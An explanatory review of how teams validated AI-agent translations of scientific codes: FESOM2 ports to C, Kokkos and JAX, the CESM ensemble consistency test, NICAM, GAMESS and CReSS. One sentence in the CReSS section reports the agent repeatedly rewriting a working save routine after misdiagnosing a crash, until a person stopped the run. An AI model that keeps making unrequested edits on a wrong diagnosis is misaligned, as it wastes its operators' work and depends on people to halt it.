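The same kind of switch helps locate faults. The team can freeze temperature and salinity, remove the wind, or stop the ice from moving. Three or four short runs with different combinations usually narrow a disagreement to one part of the model before anyone reads code.

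Narrowing a fault further requires finer comparisons, because in a chaotic model almost any error soon makes everything differ. One time step of FESOM2 consists of about seventeen substeps. The team added code to both the Fortran and the port that writes out a few variables at selected points after every substep, and a script then finds the first substep at which the two disagree. (With this code switched off, the output of the Fortran stays byte-for-byte the same.)

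A disagreement after a substep can still come from a wrong kernel or from a correct kernel that received slightly different inputs. To tell which, the team gives both programs the same artificial field, runs each kernel once and compares the results point by point. When a kernel comes directly after a step that magnifies tiny differences, the port overwrites the kernel's inputs with the values the reference code wrote out, so that only the kernel's own arithmetic can differ.

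Range checks run all the time and report any value outside its physical limits, such as an impossible temperature.

The last tool is specific to parallel computing. The model divides the work by cutting the mesh into patches and giving each to a separate process. Each process also keeps copies of the points just outside its patch, called the halo, because calculations at the edge need them. The processes must exchange data to refresh these copies whenever the originals change. If a routine skips this exchange, the halo is stale and the process calculates with old numbers. The stale-halo probe copies a field, exchanges the copy and compares it with the original, and any halo point that differs was stale.

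### The validation ladder

For the step from C to Kokkos, the team arranged its checks in tiers, which it calls a validation ladder.

At the bottom, each Kokkos kernel has a twin, the C version of the same kernel, which stays in the source code. When the check is on, the running model does the following every time it calls the kernel:

1. It stores the result of the Kokkos kernel.
2. It runs the C twin on the same data.
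3. It records the largest difference between the two results.
4. It puts the Kokkos result back and continues.

In a run on single CPU threads, the largest difference must be exactly zero. The check does not disturb the simulation, so it can stay on throughout a production run. The Los Alamos workflow compared kernels on fixed test inputs, which let some incomplete kernels pass. Here the inputs are the simulated ocean's states, which change at every step. The twin also has its own copy of every constant, so one mistyped coefficient in the Kokkos version makes the results differ. The check cannot find an error that is already in the C, because a faithful Kokkos version contains it too.

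The next tier covers the whole model. On the realistic mesh, the Kokkos version had to match the C version byte for byte in every field, in thirteen monthly snapshots over a simulated year of 17,280 steps, and it did. The match holds only when both runs divide the mesh among the same number of processes (256 in this test), because the division determines the order in which the model adds numbers.

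Exact agreement also limited how the agent could write the code. Some kernels loop over the mesh edges and add a contribution to the point at each end, so the total at a point depends on the order of the edges. The Kokkos code keeps the order of the C loop, but on a GPU many threads add at once and the order varies. The agent could have made threaded runs repeatable by rewriting these kernels so that each point collects its own contributions in a fixed order. But that order differs from the C order, so the code would have failed the exact comparison on the CPU, which the team kept.

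The paper describes the multithreaded CPU version inconsistently. Its conclusions report byte-identical results over a full year, but its description of the ladder allows differences of up to about 10⁻¹² per step in kernels that sum across threads. The claim for the single-threaded version is not in doubt.

A short test of the GPU version runs before every commit. The model runs for twenty steps with the realistic mesh and active sea ice, and a script checks that each field's difference from the CPU result stays within a limit set for that field. Rounding and summation order on the GPU produce steady differences of about 10⁻³ in temperature and 10⁻⁴ in velocity per step. A real bug produces differences about a thousand times larger, so twenty steps are enough to tell the two apart.

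The top tier is a run of one or more years, compared with both the C version and the original Fortran. The team repeated a one-year run after every performance change that touched the GPU code. The first complete GPU version was 3.8 times slower than the CPU version, node for node, and spent most of each step copying data between the two processors. After many changes, it was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on the high-resolution meshes. All the optimisations left the single-threaded CPU results bit-identical.

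### A constant of 0.1 that became 0.000000001

The most expensive error was one number. FESOM2 advances its currents with a second-order Adams–Bashforth scheme, which estimates the change over the coming time step from the present and the previous one:

u(new) = u + Δt × [(3/2 + ε) F(now) − (1/2 + ε) F(previous)]

Here u is the velocity, Δt the time step, F the rate at which the forces change the velocity, and ε a small offset that stabilises the scheme. The Fortran code sets ε to 0.1, but the port set it to 10⁻⁹, which is practically zero.

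The port ran normally in quick tests with a short time step. At the production step of 1,800 seconds, it ran normally for about 110 simulated days and then became unstable in the central Arctic. Finding the cause took several sessions because the agent relied on a code comment that gave the wrong value for the constant.

Textbook numerical analysis roughly explains the pattern. Because the Earth rotates, a current with no other force acting on it moves in circles at a rate f, which is highest near the poles, at about 1.46 × 10⁻⁴ per second. With ε at zero, the scheme speeds up such a current by a fraction of about (fΔt)⁴/4 per step. Near the pole, with steps of 1,800 seconds, this is just over 0.1% per step, but over the 5,280 steps in 110 days it multiplies the current by at least 500. With the 500-second steps used in the early port, the current grows by only about 15% over the same 110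 days. With ε at 0.1 and the long step, the current instead loses about 0.6% per step, and the instability never starts. This estimate leaves out friction and many other parts of the real model, but it shows how an error that does no harm in short tests can still make a long production run fail.

The team drew two rules from the episode. A port must run for one to two model years in the production configuration before anyone accepts it, and the agent must quote every constant from the source line itself, which is how the comment was finally exposed. The twin check would not have caught the error if the C version had the same wrong constant, because the two versions would have agreed exactly.

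### Stale halos and other errors

The hardest halo error also depended on the time step. The model uses two coefficients to calculate the heat and moisture passing between air and water. The Fortran computes them for each patch and its halo, but the port computed them only for the patch. The sea-ice routine also uses the coefficients in the halo, where the port's values were stale. Neighbouring processes therefore calculated slightly different ice along their shared edge, and so slightly different wind stress on the water. Terms from the two sides then no longer cancelled in the equation for sea-surface height, and the model stopped conserving water.

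This instability grows with the square of the time step. At 500 seconds the model kept running despite it, but at 1,800 seconds the model crashed. The Fortran was stable at 1,800 seconds, so the team knew the port had introduced the error. They ran the stale-halo probe on all the suspect fields at once, and it identified the two coefficients. Errors of this type are invisible on a single process and appear only at some process counts.

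The paper also recommends checking for halo errors by requiring byte-identical output for different numbers of processes. This is hard to reconcile with its observations that the number of processes changes the order of the sums and that even the original Fortran gives slightly different values at a few coastal points.

The other classes cost less time:

| Error in the port | Symptom | Check that exposed it |
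|---|---|---|
| One routine allocates an array without its halo and another reads the halo | Crash at the second step, only with several processes; ice seven million metres thick at one point | Range check |
| Wrong spacing between water columns in memory | A slope a thousand times too steep, salinity near 60 at the first step, solver failure at the second | Comparison of single kernels |
| Processes exchange a field that no routine has computed | The field stays at zero, with no effect until a later routine uses it | Range check |
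| Values stored per vertex but used per triangle, or the reverse | Wrong layer thicknesses and volumes | Output after each substep |
| A default from the source code in place of the value in the settings file | A persistent bias in one region | Multi-year comparison |

The field that stays at zero shows how agreement between versions can mislead. When the agent added a new phase, it compared the model with the previous version, where the field was also zero, so the two matched bit for bit. The team's remedy was to check, as soon as the first routine that uses a field is ported, whether the port also contains a routine that fills it.

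One GPU bug took an inventive search to find. After the agent moved the halo exchange to the GPU, the current values of one field were on the GPU, but a CPU routine still used an old copy. Tests on the small mesh did not reveal the bug for several saved versions. On the realistic mesh with sea ice, the difference grew to about 0.4, compared with a normal floor of 10⁻³.

To find which of the four suspect fields needed its copying step, a diagnostic test left all the copying in place and then overwrote the CPU copies with "not a number", a special value that spoils every calculation that uses it. Removing the copies one at a time would have changed the timing on the GPU and therefore the order of the sums, which is enough to alter the run in a chaotic model. Overwriting three of the fields had no effect, because only the GPU used them. The fourth was the water velocity at the vertices, which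 the wind-stress formula needs, and the run failed at once. The bug could appear only with active sea ice, which is why the twenty-step test includes sea ice.

The team writes that its ladder catches each of these failures with little effort. This is fair for the errors in the table, but less so for the constant and the worst halo bug. Also, the catalogue can contain only errors that some check found.

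### How close the port came

The team compared the C version with the Fortran over five simulated years, 1958 to 1962, using the same weather data and settings. The area-weighted root-mean-square difference between their five-year average maps was 0.006 °C for sea-surface temperature and 0.002 units for salinity, which is typically about 35 units in the ocean. The differences were largest in the strong boundary currents, around Antarctica and at the equator, where the ocean varies most. In both versions the sea surface cooled by 0.13 °C over the five years, matching to within 0.001 °C, and below 700 metres the two were statistically indistinguishable.

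Sea-ice velocity showed the weakest agreement between the port and the Fortran. After one year, ice velocity on the GPU had a correlation of about 0.92 with the Fortran but 0.9998 with the C version, so the disagreement arose in the translation from Fortran to C, not in the move to the GPU. The team does not explain the disagreement, which could be a remaining error or ordinary chaotic variation. Distinguishing the two would require a sample of slightly perturbed Fortran runs, and the paper reports none. Climate modellers developed the ensemble consistency test as a formal procedure for this kind of comparison.

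The GPU version's other results are very close to the C version's after one year. Sea-surface temperature has a correlation that rounds to 1.0 and an average difference of 0.0001 °C, and the correlations for salinity, ice concentration and ice thickness are all above 0.9999. The team says the GPU version's drift from the C version is about three orders of magnitude smaller than the difference between C and Fortran, but the published numbers support a somewhat smaller gap. For ice velocity, the shortfall from perfect correlation is about 370 times smaller between GPU and C than between C and Fortran.

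### The case for statistical agreement

The team thinks bit-for-bit agreement between the Fortran and the C is unattainable, because the two languages need different compilers, and unnecessary, because scientists use such a model for its averages and variability. The team therefore requires exact equality only for the step from C to Kokkos, where one compiler builds both versions and any differing bit means that something is wrong.

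The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. The position of one eddy on one day in 1961 does not matter in a climate simulation, so a port that puts it elsewhere is no worse. Whether exact agreement is attainable depends on how much control a team has over compilers and mathematical libraries, and the FESOM2 team did not try to find out how close to exact agreement it could get. The ForTress project treats bitwise-identical results between Fortran and Python as a practical goal.

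Giving up exactness left the translation from Fortran to C less well verified than the one from C to Kokkos. The Kokkos version matches the C version byte for byte over a simulated year. The evidence that the C version matches the Fortran is limited to similar averages over five simulated years and the finer comparisons the team made while hunting for bugs. Any error missed in the first step is now in all the later versions, and checking them against the C version will not find it.

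### A second port and a leak that took decades to show

In August 2026 much the same group reported another translation in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues, 2026). The new version uses JAX, a Python library that runs numerical programs on GPUs and can also calculate how a result responds to each input. The team again used Claude Code, with the newer models Opus 4.8 and Fable. It translated the C version, not the Fortran, after the team had added more physics to the C and checked each addition against output from the Fortran.

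This port shows that a test can be looser than exact equality but stricter than matching averages. JAX kernels that work point by point had to agree with the C to about one part in 10¹⁵, which is the level of rounding, and those that add up contributions in a different order had to agree to about one part in 10¹². Further tests ran several steps in a row, because some errors affect only the values the model carries from one step to the next.

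The team then used the assembled model to simulate 1958 to 2019 and compared the results with the Fortran version's, to reveal mistakes from either translation step. For 1980 to 2009, average sea-surface temperatures differ by 0.004 °C between the two programs. Each program's temperatures differ from observations by 0.61 °C, about 150 times as much. The largest monthly difference in sea-ice area is 0.5% in the Arctic and 1.1% in the Antarctic.

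An earlier version of this port lost fresh water. The model corrects the flow of fresh water into the ocean so that it balances over the whole globe, and an error in this correction lost a little water at every step. The only symptom was a slow drift in salinity over decades, which a shorter run would have missed. Because every kernel had passed its own test, the team concluded that the fault must be where two kernels join, and it checked the model's budgets to find which one failed to balance.

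A five-year comparison like the one in June would probably not have revealed such a leak, although the June port could not have had this particular bug because it handled the sea surface more simply. In the corrected version, Koldunov and colleagues still see a difference in average salinity that grows steadily, reaching 0.00003 units after 62 years. That is too small to have a practical effect on a hindcast, but a steady trend is less reassuring than a difference that fluctuates around zero, as the temperature difference does.

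Gavin takes the JAX work as proof that agents can translate a full ocean model quickly without compromising the physics. He offers an informed outside opinion of the preprint and does not report running the code.

### Limits

The team calls the June port a strong worked example, not a controlled experiment. It covers one ocean model, ported by one team with one main agent to one main target. Nobody has yet compared the route through C with a direct translation under the same checks, so translating in two stages may not be necessary, particularly with newer language models. The team proposes making that comparison with several models and the same ladder of checks.

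The evidence also applies to only one configuration. About 195,000 lines of FESOM2 remain untranslated, including ocean biology and the links to an atmosphere model. Some options in the translated routines are empty placeholders because the chosen configuration never uses them. The long comparisons run the model with weather from past decades, so a projection for a much warmer ocean may execute branches of the code that these runs seldom or never reached.

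For these reasons the institute is not retiring the Fortran. Koldunov and colleagues keep it as the single authoritative version and call the ports "code shadows". Useful changes made in a shadow can be carried back to the Fortran. As of June, the Kokkos version still lacked several vertical-coordinate options and the physics packages for coupled climate runs. It also could not save its state and resume from it, which a simulation of several decades on a shared supercomputer has to do many times.

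## The ensemble consistency test for climate models

Since 2015, developers of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a climate model built mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), have had a formal procedure for telling errors from chaotic variation. In the FESOM2 port, it remained unclear which of the two explained the differences in sea-ice velocity.

The Community Earth System Model (CESM) gives bit-for-bit identical results only when the same version runs on the same machine with the same number of processors. Before 2015, checking it on another machine meant simulating several hundred years, typically 400, and comparing the output with the same simulation on a trusted machine. A senior climate scientist then decided whether the two looked alike. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*,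 replaced this compute-intensive and subjective comparison with a statistical test of whether the new runs could plausibly have come from the original setup.

### How much the old program varies

The first half of the procedure measures the variability of the accepted version, and NCAR's engineers carry it out once for each version that changes the climate:

1. They run the accepted version 151 times for one simulated year. The runs differ only in a random change of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting air temperatures, which chaos soon amplifies.
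2. For each run, they average every output variable over the year and over the globe. The test uses 120 of the atmosphere model's 134 variables, because the rest are redundant or never vary. Each run is now a list of 120 numbers.
3. They standardise each number by subtracting the variable's mean over the 151 runs and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 2 then means two standard deviations above normal, whatever the original unit.
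4. They convert the 120 standardised numbers into principal components.

The last step is necessary because 52 of the 120 global averages are highly correlated (above 0.9). A run with slightly more cloud than usual could therefore look abnormal on a dozen variables at once. Principal components are weighted sums of the variables, with weights given by the eigenvectors of the variables' covariance matrix. The first component varies most from run to run, and each later one varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In CESM, the first component accounts for about 21% of the variance and the second for 17%.

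The components also expose odd combinations. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of heavy rain with no clouds, where each value alone might be normal. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the model had only two variables, cloud cover c and rainfall r, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.9. The two components are then

(c + r)/√2, with variance 1.9, and (c − r)/√2, with variance 0.1.

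A run with c = −1.5 and r = 1.5 has ordinary values for both variables and for the first component, which is 0. Its second component is −2.12, which is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean because that component's standard deviation is only 0.32.

Here the error shows up in the component with the smaller variance. For this reason, Baker and colleagues keep 50 components, whereas analysts usually keep only the few with the largest variance.

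### The pass rule

To test a new compiler, machine or code version, a developer runs the model three times, simulating one year each time, and converts each run into 50 component scores using the means, standard deviations and weights from the ensemble. NCAR ships these statistics and weights in a small file with each version of the model, so users do not have to create an ensemble. A score is out of range if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean. The new configuration fails if at least three components are each out of range in at least two of the three runs.

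Here are two invented cases, with the numbers of the out-of-range components:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Out of range in two or more runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 4, 19 | 19, 33, 47 | 8, 33 | 19, 33 | Pass |
| Machine B | 4, 19 | 19, 33, 47 | 4, 33 | 4, 19, 33 | Fail |

Both machines have seven out-of-range scores, about as many as chance alone would produce. A normally distributed score falls outside two standard deviations 4.55% of the time, and 4.55% of 150 scores is about seven. A rule that rejected a version for any single out-of-range score would reject about 999 of every 1,000 correct versions. But the same component rarely falls out of range twice by chance, which is why machine B fails.

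Price-Broncucia and colleagues set out the arithmetic. With r = 0.0455, the probability that one component is out of range in at least two of three runs is

p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006.

The probability that this happens to three or more of 50 components is then about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues, who chose the thresholds by simulation, give the false-alarm rate as 0.5%. The rate for a real ensemble is somewhat higher than the formula gives because the ensemble provides only an estimate of each component's spread.

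### What the one-year test caught

Baker and colleagues first tried five changes that should not matter, such as switching compilers or turning off optimisation. All five passed, with at most two components out of range. Climate scientists then suggested eleven parameter changes that should alter the climate, and ten of them failed clearly. Cutting dust emissions by 18% put nine components out of range. Changing how fast deep storm clouds over the ocean turn water into rain put 45 out of range.

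The eleventh change was a 10% reduction in the horizontal diffusion that smooths the model's finest detail. It passed, with only one component out of range. Diffusion affects extremes, such as the heaviest rainfall, but hardly changes a global yearly average.

The test also found accidental errors. When a new version of the sea-ice code replaced the old one, supposedly without changing the climate, CESM failed the test on every supported machine. With each of three compilers on NCAR's main machine, 19 or 20 components were out of range. The developers then found several errors in the ice code that its own tests had missed.

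An early version of the test, which used a different score, failed on only one machine, Argonne National Laboratory's Mira. An error in the code that generates random clouds caused the failure. The error appeared only on computers that store the bytes of a number in the reverse of the usual order.

One compiler version with aggressive optimisation put 38 components out of range. The developers stopped using that combination instead of searching 1.5 million lines of code for the cause.

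Borderline results were harder to interpret. On nine other supported combinations of machine and compiler, CESM passed on six and failed on three, and each failure had four or five components out of range. Repeated tests on two of those three gave some passes and some failures.

### Nine time steps instead of a year

Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) found in *Nine time steps* that the same method works after nine half-hour steps. By then the tiny temperature change has reached nearly every variable but does not yet hide the effects of a real error. This version uses 350 ensemble runs and the global averages of 108 variables at the ninth step. Each run uses about a seventieth of the processor time of a one-year run.

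At that price, Milroy and colleagues could make 30 runs of each changed version and apply the pass rule to all 4,060 ways of choosing three of them. The share that fails is a more informative result than a single pass or fail. All ten parameter changes that the one-year test had caught failed in 100% of the combinations. The two tests disagreed about some other deliberate changes:

| Change | Failures, one-year test | Failures, nine-step test |
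|---|---|---|
| Different random-number generator in the radiation code | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method for the air flow | 2.5% | 100% |
| 10% less horizontal diffusion | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Surfaces north of 57° N reflect no sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Soil drainage coefficient 10,000 times larger | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The first two changes should not affect the long-term climate, so those failures of the nine-step test are misleading. A GPU translation that draws its random numbers differently could fail in the same way without containing a mistake. Milroy and colleagues recommend running the short test first and the one-year test only after a failure. If the code then passes the one-year test, someone who understands the change has to judge whether it matters.

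The last two changes were designed to go undetected by the short test. None of the changes that scientists and engineers had suggested went undetected, which is reassuring. But those were deliberate edits to a working model, and a language model may make different mistakes.

### Errors that a global average hides

If an error shifts a variable by δ over a fraction f of the globe, the global average moves by only f × δ. The CESM grid of 2015 had 48,602 columns of air. If all columns had the same area, a 10 °C error in one column would move the global average by 0.0002 °C. Averaging over a year further reduces the effect of an error that occurs only in one season.

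How easily a test can detect a small shift in an average depends on how much that average normally varies between runs. The glacier change affected only 0.36% of grid cells, and Milroy and colleagues expected it to pass both tests. The short test detected it because four variables that describe sunlight under clear skies are almost identical in all ensemble runs during the first hours. A year into the simulation, feedbacks had obscured the difference.

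The test cannot detect an error in code that never runs, because that code cannot change the averages. The short test's nine steps cover the first hours of 1 January, when almost no sunlight reaches the far north, so it could not detect a change that stopped surfaces there from reflecting sunlight. The one-year test includes the Arctic summer and still missed this change in more than half of the combinations. Both tests would miss an error in a branch that runs only in a much warmer climate. The standard configuration also prescribes where the sea ice is and switches off its movement, so a pass provides no evidence about the code that moves the ice.

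*HECT* (2020) argues that the test discards information and is therefore more likely to miss changes that alter the climate. It proposes an alternative that also shows where and when the new runs differ. Price-Broncucia and colleagues reply that, in their experience, a realistic change to the atmosphere model almost always shifts some global average, but they concede that this is not true of the ocean. In CESM's ocean model, averaging erased the effect of some changes, and the ocean version of the test compares the runs at every grid point. A test for a port like FESOM2 would face the same difficulty.

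### A larger model and a persistent false alarm

CESM has grown, and its atmosphere model now writes 275 usable variables by default. Price-Broncucia and colleagues found that 130 components are needed to capture 95% of the variance in these variables. With that many components and the old threshold, the formula above gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%. They therefore widened the acceptable range to 2.24 standard deviations and increased the ensemble to 1,800 runs of seven steps each. A small ensemble underestimates the spread of the minor components, and *A Statistical Investigation of the CESM Ensemble Consistency Testing Framework* had already shown that this causes more false alarms.

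The same method worked for a second atmosphere model, MPAS-A, with 200 runs, 26 components and 12 steps. Harmless changes failed in fewer than 0.5% of combinations. Parameter changes became detectable at between 1% and 10%, depending on the parameter.

The fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies and adds with a single rounding, still causes failures. With it enabled, CESM failed the short test in 92% of combinations on one computer and 77% on another. With it disabled, the rates were 2.1% and zero. MPAS-A failed in 88% of combinations with the instruction and 0.1% without it. The instruction had also caused the borderline failure on Mira. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear.

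GPU compilers routinely use the instruction, so a correct port may fail the test. The test also cannot yet check a port that switches to single precision (about seven decimal digits), because rounding erases the tiny changes made to the starting values.

### The test on AI-translated code

Nobody appears to have published a result of the full CESM test, including its pass rule, on AI-translated code. The closest work is the port of the atmosphere model NICAM to Kokkos, which Claude Code wrote from the Fortran without an intermediate C version. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* describes a simpler test based on the CESM one.

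The team ran the Fortran and Kokkos versions 100 times each for ten simulated days, starting both from the same set of temperature fields perturbed by up to 10⁻¹⁰ °C. From the last five days of each run, it computed 59 quantities, including energy and water budgets and the global averages and variability of the main fields, and standardised each one with the mean and standard deviation of the Fortran runs. For each version, 95.3% of the 5,900 scores were within two standard deviations of the Fortran mean. A normal distribution would give about 95.4%.

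With 100 translated runs instead of three, this comparison can detect much smaller shifts than the CESM rule, but it is weaker in other respects. The team did not compute principal components, so an unusual combination of normal values, like the rain without clouds, could go unnoticed. The team also set no threshold for failure. The overall share of 95.3% is not very sensitive, because a single quantity wrong in every run would lower it by only about 1.6 percentage points. The team's separate charts for each quantity are better evidence, and they show substantial overlap between the two versions.

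Ten days is also too short to reveal a slow leak like the one in the JAX version of FESOM2, which took decades of simulated time to show. The ensemble runs used a 56 km grid, so they did not test the 14 km grid on which the team also measured the port's speed.

The one translation error that the paper describes in detail was found earlier. The agent had tested each routine on inputs saved from the Fortran, requiring results to agree to about one part in 10¹³, and all the physics routines passed. But when the team ran the whole model for a few dozen steps, the infrared radiation reaching the ground was systematically wrong. The port lacked the code that computes the surface temperature at the start, and the routine tests had missed this because the saved inputs included that temperature. The team used the energy budget to trace the error to the missing step.

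More than a third of the instructions that people gave the agent (283 of 797) were for work on the ensembles and other verification. The team says human review and limits on its Claude subscription held the project back more than the speed of translation did.

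## GAMESS and CReSS: comparing old and new code number by number

A test on global averages can miss an error that affects only a few grid cells. Two papers from August 2026 describe a finer comparison, in which a team checks individual numbers from an AI-modified Fortran program against the same numbers from the original. The team working on GAMESS, a quantum-chemistry package, accepted no difference. Another team moved CReSS, a weather code, to a GPU. Exact agreement was unrealistic in that case, so the team set a tolerance, and people had to judge the cases that exceeded it.

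### The integrals inside GAMESS

GAMESS calculates the structure and energy of molecules from quantum mechanics. Its development began in 1977, and it has more than a million lines of Fortran, most of them in the Fortran 77 style. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents rewrote twelve GAMESS files, containing 56,448 lines and 225 subroutines, in Fortran 2008. Mark Gordon, whose group at Iowa State University maintains GAMESS, is a co-author.

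The twelve files compute two-electron integrals. GAMESS represents the electrons in a molecule with simple functions centred on the atoms, and for each combination of four functions, one integral gives the electrical repulsion between two clouds of charge. A calculation with 100 functions has nearly 13 million different integrals, and one with 200 functions has about 16 times as many. Almost every method in the package uses these integrals, so an error in them would affect most results. Shen and colleagues chose these files because a careful maintainer would be most reluctant to change them.

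The rewrite was supposed to change the form of the code but not the arithmetic. Fortran 77 programs often use undeclared variables, jump with `GO TO` statements, and share data through COMMON blocks, areas of memory that routines divide up by position. All of this makes the code harder to run on many threads or on a GPU. The new files declare every variable and state which arguments a routine reads and which it changes. They keep all 1,066 COMMON statements because other files use the same blocks.

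Thousands of older routines call into these files and could not be changed at the same time. Fortran 2008 code normally sits in modules, which alter the names that the older routines call, so the build script strips the module wrapper when it compiles each file.

Rule-based tools could have made most of these edits. Shen and colleagues think the agents contributed most in the smaller share of decisions that require understanding the code, such as working out an undeclared variable's type from the way the program uses it. The agents also left 718 `GO TO` statements in place, each with a comment, because restructuring them could have changed which integral routine runs.

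### Why a twelfth decimal place counts

GAMESS comes with 49 standard test calculations, and its users treat the published energies as correct to the last digit. Shen and colleagues therefore counted a change in the twelfth decimal place of an energy as a failure.

GAMESS reports energies in hartrees, and chemists don't need that digit because they are usually content with an accuracy of about a thousandth of a hartree. The digit is useful for detecting possible bugs. Nobody was going to read 56,000 lines of machine-written code, and with a tolerance of zero, nobody has to decide whether a small difference is rounding or a bug.

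Exact agreement was possible because the translation stayed within Fortran, ran on a CPU and kept the order of the arithmetic. The team's rules forbade reordering sums, merging loops or rewriting loops to process several numbers at once, and the team compiled with only light optimisation. Even unchanged Fortran can give different results on different machines. GAMESS's *Input Examples* (1994), a chapter of the manual, warned users that the last digit of the energy could differ. The team therefore made the exact comparison against output that the agents had captured from a build of the original.

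A script keeps the lines of each log that matter to a chemist, such as energies, gradients and convergence messages, and drops times and host names. It reports a failure if any remaining line differs. Because the script compares only printed output, it would miss a difference beyond the last printed digit.

### How agents and people divided the work

The team ran Anthropic's Claude Code in three roles, each with its own instructions and its own copy of the source. A file passed through these steps:

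1. A conversion agent writes the new file, a log of the changes and a small test program.
2. It compiles the test program once with the old file and once with the new one, and compares the outputs. The inputs are pseudo-random but the same both times. Across all files, the test programs covered about 255,000 groups of integrals.
3. It builds a complete GAMESS in which only this file is new, and runs 51 tests (the 49 standard ones and two additions). It also runs the maintainers' own regression suite, which allows a tolerance.
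4. A testing agent repeats the comparison in its own copy and adds difficult inputs, chosen where the integrals are most likely to lose precision.
5. A review agent checks the style, partly by counting. For example, the number of comments marking a postponed COMMON block must equal the number of COMMON statements, so an agent cannot skip one silently.
6. Two people approve the change before it enters the shared code.

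Agents also wrote their own working rules in files that load at the start of every session, and people approved each revision. The project used four successive versions of Claude, and switching models never forced the team to redo work.

### Wrong versions that looked right

Eleven of the twelve files were arithmetically correct on the first attempt. The error in the other one came from faithful translation. GAMESS labels each integral with four numbers, I, J, K and L, and packs them into one 64-bit word as

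I × 2⁴⁸ + J × 2³² + K × 2¹⁶ + L.

The original declares the array that receives these integer words as real (floating-point), and the agent copied the declaration. The new file was wrong, even though it compiled cleanly, followed every rule in the style guide and passed the tests on pseudo-random inputs.

The failure probably comes from how Fortran stores numbers. When a program assigns an integer to a real variable, Fortran converts the value, which changes the bits. For example, suppose a program packs the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 into a 64-bit integer and assigns it to a real variable. If another routine then reads those bits as an integer, it unpacks 17136, 32, 48 and 64. Shen and colleagues do not explain why the old build gave correct answers with the same declaration.

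The tests on random inputs had missed the error because the faulty path runs only when a buffer overflows, which takes a long sequence of real integrals. The first standard test exposed it. The energy after the first iteration was −61.29 hartrees instead of −37.17, and the run later stopped without finding a stable shape for the molecule. An agent then wrote a script that restored one original subroutine at a time, and in five rounds it narrowed 38 subroutines down to the faulty one. Declaring the array as 64-bit integers fixed the error. The agent added a rule to the style guide requiring a check for this construction in every file, and the check found two more instances in the same file. In total, six of the 55,916 new lines were wrong.

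A second problem made faulty tests of three files look correct. The agents had captured the reference output of the small test programs before the team settled on a compiler flag that makes ordinary integers eight bytes long. The old and new code were both compiled without the flag, so their outputs matched. The mismatch appeared only after the team standardised the flag, when 26, 36 and 105 pairs of lines changed in the three outputs. Comparing two outputs cannot reveal a mistake in the procedure that produced both. The 51 full tests avoided this problem because their reference results came from a production-equivalent build.

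The rewrite also exposed old flaws. For example, one routine declares a COMMON block with two integers and another declares the same block with four. This had done no harm because the routines use different parts of the block. The agents recorded such cases as known issues and left them unchanged.

### What 612 clean runs cover

Each of the twelve new files went through 51 tests, and none of the 612 runs showed a difference in any output line that matters to a chemist. A build with all twelve files also passed. The final round of testing took seven and a half hours.

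The main weakness is that the tests are small. GAMESS's *Input Examples* (2012) calls the standard set a "simplistic verification" of the installation and warns that it will not reveal problems that occur in larger runs. The packed-label bug was in code that runs only during a long enumeration. The first small test happened to trigger it, but code that needs a larger molecule might never run in any of the 51 tests. Only one of the tests, a calculation on water that the team added, uses functions more complicated than the d type, so there is little evidence that the code handles those functions correctly.

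Shen and colleagues are testing the files on the larger suites that GAMESS provides. They ran everything on a desktop workstation. The production version of GAMESS does not yet include the new files.

### CReSS and the saved typhoon

CReSS, the Cloud Resolving Storm Simulator, is a regional weather model used to study typhoons and heavy rain, in development since 1998. In *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to move part of it to a GPU. The program stays in Fortran, and the agent adds OpenACC annotations to its loops.

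The original code contained 387 OpenMP regions, and the team treated each one as a kernel. OpenMP here divides a loop among the cores of a CPU. The test case was a real typhoon over the western Pacific in September 2022, on a grid of about 100 million points with a horizontal spacing of 2 km. The team ported the 162 regions that run in this case.

Kernels need to be tested on realistic inputs, because arbitrary numbers may never trigger the conditions that occur in a storm. The team ran the original program for 360 time steps, or 30 simulated minutes, and saved the data that entered and left each kernel the last time it ran. The technique is older than coding agents. *KGen*, a Python tool, extracted more than thirty kernels from a million-line climate model, along with the data needed to run and check them. The FESOM2 kernel twins perform a similar check inside the running model, while saved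 data lets a developer test one kernel on its own in a small program.

For each kernel, the agent first wrote a small program that loads the saved inputs and runs the original loop on the CPU. If its result did not match the saved output, the agent had saved the wrong data. The agent then copied this program, added the OpenACC annotations, ran it on the GPU and compared the result with the same output. The comparison uses a relative error for every element,

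e = |z − y| / max(|y|, 10⁻²⁰),

where z is the new value and y the saved one. A kernel passes if no element exceeds 10⁻⁵. CReSS calculates in single precision, so the tolerance is roughly a hundred times the gap between neighbouring numbers.

Saving the right data took most of the effort. The complete program needed more than 2,000 save points, so an agent that got 99% of them right would still leave about 20 wrong, and each failure could require another hour-long run. Some arrays are tiny placeholders when a physics option is off, and trying to save them at full size crashes the program. In one trial, the agent blamed the saving routine for such a crash and kept rewriting it until a person stopped the run. The team later required the agent to look for similar mistakes before restarting the simulation. In trials with 15 kernels, successful runs then needed one to three restarts, compared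 with up to seven before.

On one node, the finished GPU version takes 1.88 seconds per time step, while the original takes 9.51 seconds on the node's 72 CPU cores, a speed-up of 5.1 times.

### Where the small differences come from

Five of the 162 kernels still exceeded the tolerance after the agent and a developer had looked for mistakes, each because of a single element. Hoshino and colleagues trace the differences to floating-point arithmetic and built-in functions but do not separate every contribution.

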